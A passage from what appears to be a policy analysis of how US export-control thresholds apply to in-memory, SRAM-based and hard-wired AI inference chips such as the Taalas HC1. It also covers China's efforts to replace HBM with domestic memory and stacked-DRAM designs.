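The flash chip cannot use its 48 tiers together, even in theory, because they share column wires and converters. Counting all of them as if they computed together, as this view would at its most extreme, would give a TPP of about 1,120 instead of 23. BIS also defines a multiply-accumulate step as one that produces a result, D = A × B + C, and an analogue chip has no usable result until a converter has read the current. The speed of the array and converters together is therefore the better measure.

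The converters do not set a firm maximum either. Narayanan and colleagues found that shortening the measurement makes their chip faster but its results gradually less accurate, and there is no obvious point at which the results become too poor to count. The 64-core chip runs at 63.1 trillion operations per second in its faster mode and 16.1 trillion in its more precise one. Its TPP is calculated from the faster mode, so it is 505 even if a customer always uses the slower mode, which would give 129.

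In most cases, the manufacturer's advertised speed determines the score. Mythic's chip scores 200 on that basis. Narayanan and colleagues list 16.6 trillion operations per second for what appears to be the same chip, which would give a score of 133. A manufacturer whose chip is near a threshold also has a reason to advertise a lower speed, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the chip can usefully run faster.

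Some digital in-memory chips pose a different problem because their makers advertise single-bit operations. In *Gemini Compute-In-Memory Power and Performance Application Advantages*, GSI Technology claims a little over 2,000 trillion operations per second for an array of bit processors. The 2022 entry counted bitwise operations, but the current TPP formula counts only multiply-accumulate steps. An 8-bit step takes roughly 150 single-bit operations, so the array would perform about 13 trillion steps per second and have a TPP of a little over 200. Steps on shorter numbers need far fewer operations and could give a higher TPP, so an exporter would have to check each bit length the chip supports.

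### Paragraph c and arrays that are not DRAM

The HBM control probably does not cover these chips, because they use flash, phase-change memory, resistive memory or SRAM rather than DRAM. Even if the control extends beyond DRAM, the chips would usually fall below its threshold for memory bandwidth density, because their weights stay inside the memory array.

Mythic's chip has 76 arrays with 1,024 columns each, and a measurement takes 9.6 microseconds. If every column produced a one-byte result and all the results left the chip, the output would be about 8 GB per second. Spread over 190 square millimetres, that is 0.04 GB per second per square millimetre, a fiftieth of the threshold. The chip also has no DRAM, so it scores zero on the bandwidth measure that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in January 2026.

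Ordinary flash and SRAM chips are in a less restrictive entry, 3A991, along with several kinds of analogue-to-digital converter. When BIS revised that entry in 2022, its controls applied for anti-terrorism reasons and required a licence for exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea, but not to China.

This could matter for designs like the IBM and Micron chip, whose two halves come from different factories. The logic die holds the converters, while the flash wafer holds the weights and does the multiplying. The wafer has no processing units, so if shipped alone it would probably count as flash memory. In that case, neither paragraph c nor the processor thresholds would require a licence for it, and a buyer could bond it to a logic die made elsewhere.

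## Weight-stationary chips and weights built into the silicon

In a memory array that computes, the weights stay in place while the inputs move past them, an arrangement engineers call weight-stationary. The term describes how data moves during a calculation. Engineers use it both for chips that depend on HBM and for chips that have none, but the two kinds differ in how long the weights stay in place.

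### Weights that stay for a moment

Google has used its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), in its data centres since 2015. The TPU does most of its arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of small units that each hold one weight. Inputs move along the rows from unit to unit, and running totals move down the columns.

Suppose a grid of four units holds the weights 2 and 1 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row. The input 5 moves along the top row and the input 6 along the bottom. The left column adds 5 × 2 and 6 × 3 to get 28, and the right column adds 5 × 1 and 6 × 4 to get 29. If the next inputs are 1 and 2, the same weights produce 8 and 9. The grid has now done eight multiplications after reading four weights from memory. With 100 pairs of inputs, it would do 400 multiplications with the same four reads.

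Training and prefill supply many inputs for each weight, but decode for a single user supplies only one, so the grid uses each weight once before it has to load the next block. The first TPU's 256-by-256 grid held 65,536 weights. To apply all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, it would have to load more than a million blocks for every token. Google has used HBM to supply these blocks quickly since the second-generation TPU in 2017.

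### Weights that stay as long as the model runs

Cerebras's wafers, Groq's LPUs and IBM's NorthPole hold a whole model in SRAM, spread across as many chips as it needs, until the operator loads a different one. Designs with other kinds of memory can do the same. *CHIPSMORE* (2026) uses "weight-stationary" for a design that keeps a model's original weights in resistive memory. A separate SRAM array holds LoRA weights, a small set of extra weights that adapts the model to a task.

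A chip's circuits can also be designed for one model architecture, meaning the number and shape of the layers, without having the weights built in. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) describes such a design from the company Exstill, which has not yet manufactured it. The owner can load new weights for a new task, and the weights and every user's key-value cache stay on the die.

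The word "weight-stationary" on a datasheet therefore does not reveal whether the chip needs HBM:

| How long the weights stay | Example | Where the chip gets them | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the next block arrives | Google TPU | HBM | Yes |
| Until the operator changes the model | Cerebras WSE-3, Groq 3 LPU | On-chip SRAM | No |
| For the life of the chip | Taalas HC1 | Connections in the chip's wiring | No |

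### How the HC1 stores a model

Taalas, a company founded in Toronto in 2023, announced the HC1 in February 2026. The chip runs only Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

A factory prints the layers of a chip through photomasks, plates that carry the pattern of each layer. In a mask ROM (read-only memory), that pattern contains the data. As MSOE's *ROM* (2021) explains, every cell has a transistor, and the cell's bit depends on whether the factory connects that transistor to the wire that reads the cell. Nobody can change the bit afterwards.

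*Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026), an open-source project for designing such chips, shows how this works for weights that can only be −1, 0 or +1. The factory connects each transistor to a "positive" wire, a "negative" wire or neither. The chip then adds the input, subtracts it or skips it, so it needs no multiplier.

Taalas uses longer weights. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), Ljubisa Bajic, the company's co-founder and chief executive, says that a single transistor stores four bits and does the associated multiplication. Bajic calls the method fully digital but has not explained it. In Pai's less radical account of the company's patent filing, the chip turns the signal from each cell into an ordinary bit and multiplies in separate logic. The filing does not describe that logic, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

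The HC1 does at least store weights more densely than SRAM would. It has 53 billion transistors in total. Storing its 8 billion weights in SRAM, which uses six transistors per bit, would take 144 billion transistors even at 3 bits per weight.

The weights may not be completely fixed. XPU.pub's *Taalas Technology to Boost AMD AI Performance and Efficiency* suggests that the ROM stores positions in a lookup table instead of the weights, and that the chip loads the table when it starts. Loading a new table would change every weight that refers to it, which could be enough to run a fine-tuned version of the same model.

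### What remains in SRAM

The key-value cache changes with every token, so it cannot go into a mask. The HC1 keeps it in SRAM, along with any LoRA weights.

This limits the length of a conversation. Llama 3.1 8B stores 65,536 numbers for each token of context. At one byte per number, 16,000 tokens need slightly more than 1 GB, and that much SRAM would take about 50 billion transistors, nearly as many as the entire HC1 has. The chip must therefore handle much shorter conversations, compress the cache heavily or keep part of it elsewhere. Taalas's published speed is for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, which would need about 130 MB.

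### Speed, and the cost of a new model

Taalas reports that the HC1 generates more than 17,000 tokens per second per user. An H200's memory bandwidth would limit it to 600 tokens per second on the same model with one-byte weights, or 1,200 with 4-bit weights. Taalas ran the test itself, but it also opened a public demonstration.

TSMC makes the HC1 in its 6-nanometre process, which is older than those used for Nvidia's and Cerebras's current chips. The die measures 815 square millimetres, and a card with one chip uses about 200 watts. Bajic writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the design needs no HBM, advanced packaging or liquid cooling.

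To reach this speed, Taalas compressed the weights to a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, and Bajic acknowledges that the model gives worse results than it does on a GPU. The next generation will use a standard 4-bit format.

To change the model, Taalas redesigns only two of the chip's metal layers. The company says it can go from a new set of weights to working cards in two months. The customer has to buy new chips, because the old ones can run only the old model and close variants of it. Taalas told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as a reasonable volume of customised chips. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a similar design that encodes weights in the paths of metal wires, and reports that this cuts the cost of photomasks by a factor of 112.

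XPU.pub doubts that these savings outweigh the risk of obsolescence for most customers, because models improve so quickly. AMD nevertheless completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026).

AMD (2026) plans to combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs, which use HBM. XPU.pub suggests that the GPUs could handle prefill while the hard-wired chips handle decode, much as Nvidia pairs its GPUs with LPUs. A system that includes chips without HBM can therefore still contain a lot of HBM.

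### Estimating the HC1's TPP

Taalas advertises tokens per second, not operations per second, so an outsider has to estimate the chip's TPP from its speed. At two operations per weight for each token, the formula becomes:

TPP = 2 × parameters × tokens per second × bit length ÷ 1 trillion

For 8 billion parameters and 17,000 tokens per second, that is 272 trillion operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. Attention would add about 5 percent at the context lengths in Taalas's test. But the chip looks up the half a billion parameters that represent input words rather than multiplying by them, which roughly cancels this out.

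TPP uses the bit length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied, but Taalas has published the bit length of the weights but not of the inputs. If the values in the ROM point to entries in a lookup table, those entries could also be longer than the 3 or 6 bits in the ROM. The table below gives TPP and performance density for three possible bit lengths, using the die area of 815 square millimetres for the density.

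| Bit length | TPP at the advertised speed | Performance density | Paragraph | Extra speed needed to reach paragraph a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,632 | 2.0 | None | 194% |
| 8 | 2,176 | 2.7 | None | 121% |
| 16 | 4,352 | 5.3 | b | 10% |

These figures are minimums, because BIS counts the theoretical peak speed of all the processing units on the chip. At 8 bits, a peak 10 percent above the advertised speed would give a TPP of 2,400 and put the HC1 in paragraph b. Few processors use more than 90 percent of their arithmetic capacity when serving one user, so the HC1 probably needs a licence for China, unless it qualifies for License Exception NAC.

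The peak could be much higher. One user's token passes through the model's 32 layers in turn. If each layer has its own arithmetic circuits, the circuits for the other 31 layers are either idle or processing other users' tokens. Counting the circuits for all 32 layers would give a TPP of almost 70,000 at 8 bits, which is well within paragraph a and more than three times the limit for case-by-case review.

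Power consumption suggests the real figure is lower. Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured 246 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) for one 8-bit multiply-accumulate step in a simulated 5 nanometre circuit. At that rate, 32 busy layers would use about 1,070 watts, more than five times the power of an HC1 card. The HC1's short weights should reduce the energy per step, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference. More likely, the layers share some of their circuits. Only Taalas and AMD know how many circuits are shared, and an exporter would have to work out the peak from the design.

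The difference between achieved and peak speed would be even larger for a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so about 94 percent of the weights in a hard-wired version would go unused for that token.

An exporter would have a weak argument that a chip with weights of −1, 0 and +1 has no TPP because it never multiplies anything. BIS defines the operation by its result, and adding, subtracting or skipping the input gives the same result as multiplying it by the weight.

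Exstill's design, which has loadable weights, would also need a licence. Manohararajah and Thangarasa expect it to serve 12 users at 19,921 tokens per second each with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. This takes about 813 trillion operations per second, not counting attention. At 8 bits the TPP is about 6,500, which falls under paragraph a. At 4 bits it is about 3,250, which falls under paragraph b given the planned area of 575 square millimetres.

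### The other tests

As with the Cerebras and Groq chips, paragraph c does not apply to the HC1, and its on-chip memory does not count towards the January 2026 limit on DRAM bandwidth. If the weights average 4 bits, the HC1 uses them at the equivalent of 68,000 GB per second, about 14 times the H200's memory bandwidth.

The HC1 has 53 billion transistors, more than even the 40 billion that BIS will allow in 2029 for chips without HBM. The factory would therefore have to rely on a trusted designer's figures instead.

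A hard-wired chip for a robot or a household device could qualify for the exclusion for chips not meant for data centres if its TPP were below 4,800. The HC1 cannot qualify because Taalas presents it as part of a 2.5-kilowatt server.

### A chip that cannot train

Training changes a model's weights after every batch of data, so a chip with fixed weights cannot train the model it contains or any other. LoRA weights are adjustable, but to train them a chip has to pass errors backwards through the whole model, and Taalas has not said that the HC1 can do this.

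BIS justified the HBM control on the grounds that both training and large-scale inference need HBM, and a hard-wired chip can only do inference. The exporter also knows exactly which model the customer will run. A Chinese company can already download Llama 3.1 8B and run it on a gaming card, so an HC1 would let it run the model faster but wouldn't give it a new capability. For these reasons, BIS could reasonably treat the HC1 more leniently than a GPU with the same TPP.

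The case for leniency weakens as the models grow. Taalas expects its next chip to hold 20 billion parameters, so DeepSeek R1 would need about 34 of them, compared with 1,340 of Groq's LPUs. A customer with those Taalas chips could serve a large reasoning model to many people without GPUs for decode.

Small models can also speed up large ones through speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them in one pass. The chip running the large model then reads the weights less often. Manohararajah and Thangarasa simulated this with a small model on Exstill's chip and large open models on GPUs, and found that single users would get answers up to 6.6 times as fast. A hard-wired chip could also do the drafting, which would help a company whose GPUs are short of memory bandwidth.

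Hard-wired chips could help train other models by generating text for them to learn from. They are less suitable for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because the weights of the model making the attempts have to change as it learns.

The volume condition in the January 2026 policy ties sales to China to American sales of the same product. BIS has not said whether two chips with the same circuits but different built-in models count as one product. If they do not, a version made for a Chinese customer, with a Chinese model, would have no American sales and so no allowance.

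### Does exporting the chip export the model?

In practice, the buyer of a hard-wired chip can use the model permanently, because the developer cannot revoke access as it can with a cloud service.

Copying the weights from the chip is harder. Reverse engineers have recovered data from old mask ROMs by stripping away a chip's layers and photographing the connections. But the HC1 has billions of much smaller cells, and photographs would not show a lookup table held in SRAM. A government might still consider the effort worthwhile for a leading closed model.

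In January 2025 BIS created entry 4E091, which controlled the weights of some closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule containing the entry and would rescind it. After that, the US enforced no control on model weights as such, though it still restricted particular customers and military uses. A developer planning to export a closed model in silicon would need to check for later rules.

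Even 4E091 would not have covered the model in the HC1, because Meta publishes its weights and the entry excluded open models. Meta also trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations at the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. That is less than a hundredth of the entry's threshold.

For a closed model, the legal position would depend on whether the chip counts only as hardware or also as a way of transferring technology. Under BIS's general rules, a foreign person's inspection of an item releases technology only if it actually reveals that technology. Shipping a sealed chip would not obviously meet that test, but helping the buyer read out the weights would. The developer would face the question before the chip existed, because a factory in Taiwan would need data containing the weights to make the masks.

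## Whether these designs can replace HBM in China

The United States can restrict foreign memory stacks and American processors, but it cannot stop a Chinese company from making a chip that needs neither. So far, Chinese companies have replaced HBM mainly with ordinary, slower DRAM. Chips with DRAM stacked on the processor are only starting to reach customers, and chips that hold a large model in SRAM would need far more silicon made with advanced logic processes than China can easily spare.

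### Stacks bought before the rule

The US government signalled the HBM control for nine months before announcing it. Grunewald and Akula report that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung in that time, and that Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the month before exporters had to comply.

The research group Epoch AI also starts from about 13 million stacks of 16 GB each and assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them, or 10.4 million. Its figures for Huawei's production imply that Huawei had used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025, including stacks lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for about 280,000 Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. Because Huawei also used smuggled HBM in 2025, the stockpile could supply another 150,000 chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

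Most of the stockpiled memory is HBM2E, which is too slow for Huawei's newest decode chip. The stockpile therefore prolonged production of an older product but did not provide memory for the next one.

### CXMT's progress and yields

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, leads the country's effort to make HBM, but reports of its progress conflict. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei and would start large-scale production in 2026. In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula wrote that the company was still making HBM2. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* then reported that it was already making small quantities of HBM3E.

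The most detailed account is Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), from late October. Two people familiar with the plans said that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E chips were usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier report, because the small quantities may have been samples. In late November, Downing's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) still found no Chinese maker producing HBM in volume.

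At a yield of 25 percent, CXMT has to start 2.8 times as many chips as SK hynix to get the same number of good ones. Reuters also reports that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 in tests and will probably cost more than foreign HBM3E. CXMT is going ahead because Chinese chip designers cannot get enough memory elsewhere.

### How much HBM China makes

Grunewald and Akula guessed that Chinese companies could produce about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for about 600,000 AI chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. They assumed eight stacks per chip and a 70 percent packaging yield:

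7,000,000 × 0.7 ÷ 8 ≈ 612,500 chips

The calculation works only if "dies" means finished stacks. If it means single layers of DRAM, with eight to a stack, 7 million dies make 875,000 stacks, enough for only about 77,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimates that domestic HBM will be enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in 2026. Each chip has four stacks of eight dies, so together they contain about 960,000 stacks, or 7.7 million dies. This is close to 7 million dies but far below 7 million stacks. Other Chinese designers also get some of CXMT's HBM, but not enough to bring the total to 7 million stacks.

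The estimates differ partly because of timing. Epoch AI treats forecasts of CXMT's capacity as year-end levels and allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. Together, these adjustments cut its estimate for Huawei by three-quarters. The yields reported in October also support the lower estimate.

Output should grow quickly from this small base. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

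### Huawei's own memory

Huawei says it has developed two kinds of HBM for its Ascend 950 chips. HiBL 1.0, used in the 950PR, provides 128 GB at 1,600 GB per second, and HiZQ 2.0, used in the 950DT, provides 144 GB at 4,000 GB per second, according to Techzine's *Huawei challenges Nvidia with new AI chip technology*. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) reports that Huawei has not disclosed where or how it makes either.

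HiBL 1.0 is probably not HBM in the usual sense. Epoch AI points to a purported photograph of the 950PR in which the memory seems too far from the processor to be HBM, and suggests that the memory is closer to LPDDR. Under the US formula, memory that delivers 1,600 GB per second exceeds the HBM threshold only if it covers less than 800 square millimetres. Huawei's name for the memory therefore does not show whether it meets the US definition.

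Each of the 950DT's four memory stacks has to deliver 1,000 GB per second, but a standard HBM3 stack delivers 819. If CXMT's memory runs at standard HBM3 speed, the chip would reach about 3,280 GB per second, 18 percent below Huawei's figure of 4,000.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026:

| Chip | Number | Likely memory | Bandwidth per chip (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
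| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM DRAM | 1,600 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mainly from the stockpile | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 4,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 4,000 |

On these figures, half of Huawei's AI chips contain no HBM. These HBM-free chips account for about 43 percent of total arithmetic performance and 31 percent of total memory bandwidth. The estimate for smuggled HBM is especially uncertain because it relies on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

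Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and keeps its scarce HBM for decode. For one user of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, the 950PR could generate at most about 23 tokens per second, compared with 57 on the 950DT. The 950PR is a modest substitute for chips with HBM, but no other Chinese alternative comes close to it in volume.

### Equipment controls and domestic production

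Paragraph c has no effect on a sale from CXMT to Huawei. To limit Chinese production, the United States has to restrict the machines that CXMT uses, and those restrictions are uneven.

According to Epoch AI's list of chip-stacking tools, the controls cover machines that fill the vertical holes with copper. They also cover the American company Lam Research's machines for etching the holes, but not those of its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. Most machines for bonding, aligning, cutting and inspecting the dies are uncontrolled. The Dutch company Besi, a leading maker of hybrid bonding machines, made 45 percent of its sales in China in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year. Besi also sells other equipment, so this is only a rough sign of Chinese interest in hybrid bonding.

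CXMT faces fewer restrictions than one would expect for a company of its importance. Grunewald and Akula say BIS left it off the Entity List after Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron. They also cite an analysis that found CXMT had probably acquired enough equipment for HBM production through 2026 or 2027. If that is right, the growth forecast for 2028 depends on CXMT obtaining more foreign machines or on Chinese companies building good replacements.

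Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reports that the Chinese companies Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason are developing tools for assembling HBM. YMTC, China's main flash memory maker, is developing the vertical wiring needed to stack DRAM, according to TrendForce.

CXMT's low yields are by themselves only weak evidence that the equipment controls are working, because new memory products often start with poor yields and CXMT has much less experience with HBM than its Korean rivals.

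### Chinese chips with stacked DRAM

Bonding DRAM directly onto a processor is the most advanced Chinese attempt to match HBM's speed without using it. The Shanghai company Dongfang Suanxin announced such a chip, the DF1000, in July 2026. *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (Read, 2026) reports the company's claims of 520 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 6,400 GB per second of memory bandwidth. Those figures give the chip a TPP of 8,320, about half the H200's, and a third more bandwidth than the H200. If the 70-billion-parameter model fits in its memory, the DF1000 could generate up to 91 tokens per second for one user.

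The company says its supply chain is entirely Chinese. The processor uses a 14 nanometre process, which is easier than the 5 to 7 nanometre processes used for Huawei's latest chips. ServerNews' *В Китае представлен ИИ-ускоритель DF1000 с памятью 3D DRAM* (2026) reports a claim that hybrid bonding allows ten times as many connections as traditional methods and five times the bandwidth for the same capacity.

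Dongfang Suanxin described the DF1000 as ready for mass production and expected to ship it by the end of 2026. It also planned to launch a second chip, twice as fast, in the fourth quarter. But the company's founder, Wei Shaojun, acknowledged that stacking often lowers yields and that restricted access to advanced processes still ultimately limits performance.

Other projects target smaller markets or are at an earlier stage. Guangyu Xinchen says its TC1000 chips, which also stack memory with logic, have entered mass-production deployment (Hsiao, 2026, *China-based Guangyu Xinchen says 3D-stacked edge AI chip has entered mass-production deployment*). They are for edge devices, which run AI outside data centres. Sohail (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions*, relays a Korean report that Chinese companies have several sample chips with three-dimensional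 DRAM and are working with customers. The chips' yields, cost and speed relative to HBM remain uncertain.

### Chinese in-memory and SRAM chips

Chinese work on in-memory computing has produced laboratory results and commercial chips, but for much smaller tasks. In 2023, researchers at Tsinghua University described in *Science* a chip that could learn by adjusting weights held in resistive memory. They tested it on small tasks such as recognising images and speech.

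Houmo AI's M50, launched in 2025, does arithmetic in SRAM arrays but keeps the model in up to 48 GB of LPDDR. At the company's stated memory bandwidth of about 154 GB per second, it could generate only about four tokens per second on a 70-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights. The M50 is meant for personal computers and small devices, where low power matters more than speed. In-memory arithmetic does not help much with decode if the weights must still come from slow memory outside the chip.

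There is much less evidence of a Chinese data-centre chip that holds large models entirely in SRAM, as Groq's and Cerebras's chips do. The table groups the main projects by stage of development.

| Project | Where it keeps the weights | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Slower DRAM beside the processor | On sale in large numbers |
| Guangyu Xinchen TC1000 | Memory stacked with logic | In mass-production deployment, according to the company |
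| Houmo AI M50 | LPDDR outside the chip | Commercial product for small devices |
| Dongfang Suanxin DF1000 | DRAM stacked with logic | Announced, with shipments due by the end of 2026 |
| Custom three-dimensional DRAM | DRAM stacked with logic | Samples and customer projects |
| Tsinghua memristor chip | Resistive memory | Laboratory result |

### The silicon that SRAM would need

Replacing HBM with SRAM moves most of a model's weights from memory dies to logic dies, and advanced logic is also scarce in China. SMIC, China's leading contract chip manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production has a density of 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half that of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

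The next table compares how much logic silicon each design needs to hold 70 billion weights. It leaves out key-value caches and dies that only store data.

| Design | Bits per weight | Logic process (nm) | Chips | Logic area (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT with 96 GB of HBM | 8 | 7 | 1 | 800 |
| Cerebras WSE-2, SRAM | 8 | 7 | 2 | 92,450 |
| Groq 3 LPU, SRAM | 8 | 4 | 140 | Up to 120,120 |
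| IBM NorthPole, SRAM | 8 | 12 | 313 | 250,400 |
| IBM and Micron's flash design, scaled up | 4 | 14 | 18 | 14,400 |
| Taalas HC1, built-in weights | 3 to 6 | 6 | 9 | 7,335 |

The WSE-2 is the fairest comparison with the Ascend chip because both use a process of about 7 nanometres. The WSE-2 needs about 116 times as much logic area. The Ascend chip also needs about 3,500 square millimetres of DRAM, assuming four stacks of eight 110-square-millimetre dies, but CXMT makes that DRAM, so it uses none of SMIC's manufacturing capacity.

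SRAM takes up a lot of silicon even when every cell works, and this is a larger problem for a Chinese company than poor yields. Poor yields would not necessarily rule out an SRAM design, because the company could route around faulty cores as Cerebras does.

SRAM chips generate tokens faster, so a company might need fewer copies of the model. To test this, the table below compares systems that each have the same logic area as two WSE-2 wafers. It assumes that each system runs a 70-billion-parameter model, with a 1 GB cache per user, and serves as many users as its memory allows.

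| System | HBM stacks | Tokens per second per user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 WSE-2 wafers | 0 | 1,340 | 13,400 |
| 115 Ascend 950PRs | 0 | 12.5 | 83,000 |
| 115 Ascend 950DTs (96 GB) | 460 | 42 | 125,000 |

These are theoretical limits. The wafers have room for only ten users, so most of their arithmetic units sit idle.

For a company short of both HBM and advanced logic, the 950PR makes better use of the silicon than SRAM does if users can accept slow answers. It uses no HBM and produces about six times as many tokens in total. SRAM would make sense mainly for customers who will pay a lot for speed.

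### Older processes and other ways to store weights

Older processes ease this constraint, because China can make chips with them without its most advanced production lines. But SRAM still takes up a lot of area in an older process, and NorthPole's 12 nanometre design would need nearly three times the area of the two WSE-2 wafers.

Designs that store weights more densely gain more from older processes. The flash design uses a 14 nanometre process and needs less than a sixth of the WSE-2's logic area. YMTC already uses hybrid bonding to make flash memory, so China has some of the necessary experience. But the accuracy of a Chinese version would be as uncertain as that of IBM and Micron's design.

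Chips with built-in weights are closer to commercial use. The HC1 averages about 65 million transistors per square millimetre, well below the density Epoch AI gives for SMIC's process. Whole chips don't reach the published density of their process, but a Chinese factory could still plausibly make a similar chip.

Stacked DRAM is more flexible because the buyer can change the model, and the DF1000 suggests that it can work with 14-nanometre logic. But American equipment controls also cover factories that make 14-nanometre logic, so this route does not avoid the controls entirely.

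### Evidence that HBM is the main limit

Epoch AI considers HBM supply the binding limit on Huawei's near-term production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted this shortage a year ahead. Huawei also split the Ascend 950 into one version with slower memory and one with faster memory, which makes sense if it cannot get enough HBM.

Demand supports the same conclusion. TrendForce cites a report that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for one data centre, or half of Epoch AI's estimate of the chip's 2026 production. Huawei raised the chip's price by 20 to 50 percent within two months. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, missed sales expectations as chip supply tightened.

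The 950PR probably has no HBM, yet its price rose from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000 during 2026, a larger percentage increase than for the older 910C. This increase is less conclusive than it looks because ordinary DRAM also became more expensive, and buyers who could not get a 950DT may have turned to the 950PR.

Epoch AI's forecasts through 2028 also assume that HBM will limit Huawei's chip production, so Huawei will make fewer chips than predicted if packaging or logic runs short first. Epoch AI's figures show HBM becoming less important over time. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte as Huawei's. By 2028, Nvidia's estimated advantage falls to 11 times in HBM but rises to 9 times in computing power per gigabyte. More memory would then help Huawei less unless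 its processors also improved.

### Evidence that controls speed up the search for alternatives

Some Chinese companies openly present their designs as a response to US controls. *Chinese AI chip start-up bets on 3D stacking to bypass US controls* (Cao, 2026) describes Dongfang Suanxin this way. China's National AI Industry Investment Fund is one of the company's shareholders, so the effort also has state support. The 950PR is stronger evidence, because Huawei has put it into production and is selling it in large numbers.

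However, the effect of the HBM control is hard to separate from that of other pressures. Dongfang Suanxin dates from 2024, and BIS announced the control only in December of that year. *Nvidia's future challenger?* (Chen, 2026) links the company's approach to restrictions on advanced lithography, and Wei also gave limited access to advanced processes as the reason for it.

Companies outside China, which don't face these controls, are pursuing similar designs. Nvidia sells LPUs, AMD bought Taalas, and Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on its wafers. HBM is also scarce worldwide, and Epoch AI notes that even Nvidia is considering less memory for a future flagship chip. Chinese companies would have had some reason to look for alternatives even without the controls. The controls probably made the search more urgent and made demand for domestic suppliers' products more certain.

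The two views are compatible, since a severe shortage of HBM makes an inferior substitute worth buying. But Huawei does not seem to regard slower DRAM as a lasting solution. It plans for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to have 14,400 GB per second of memory bandwidth, nine times as much as the 950PR. Epoch AI finds no sign in Huawei's plans through 2029 that the company will use low-bandwidth memory again.
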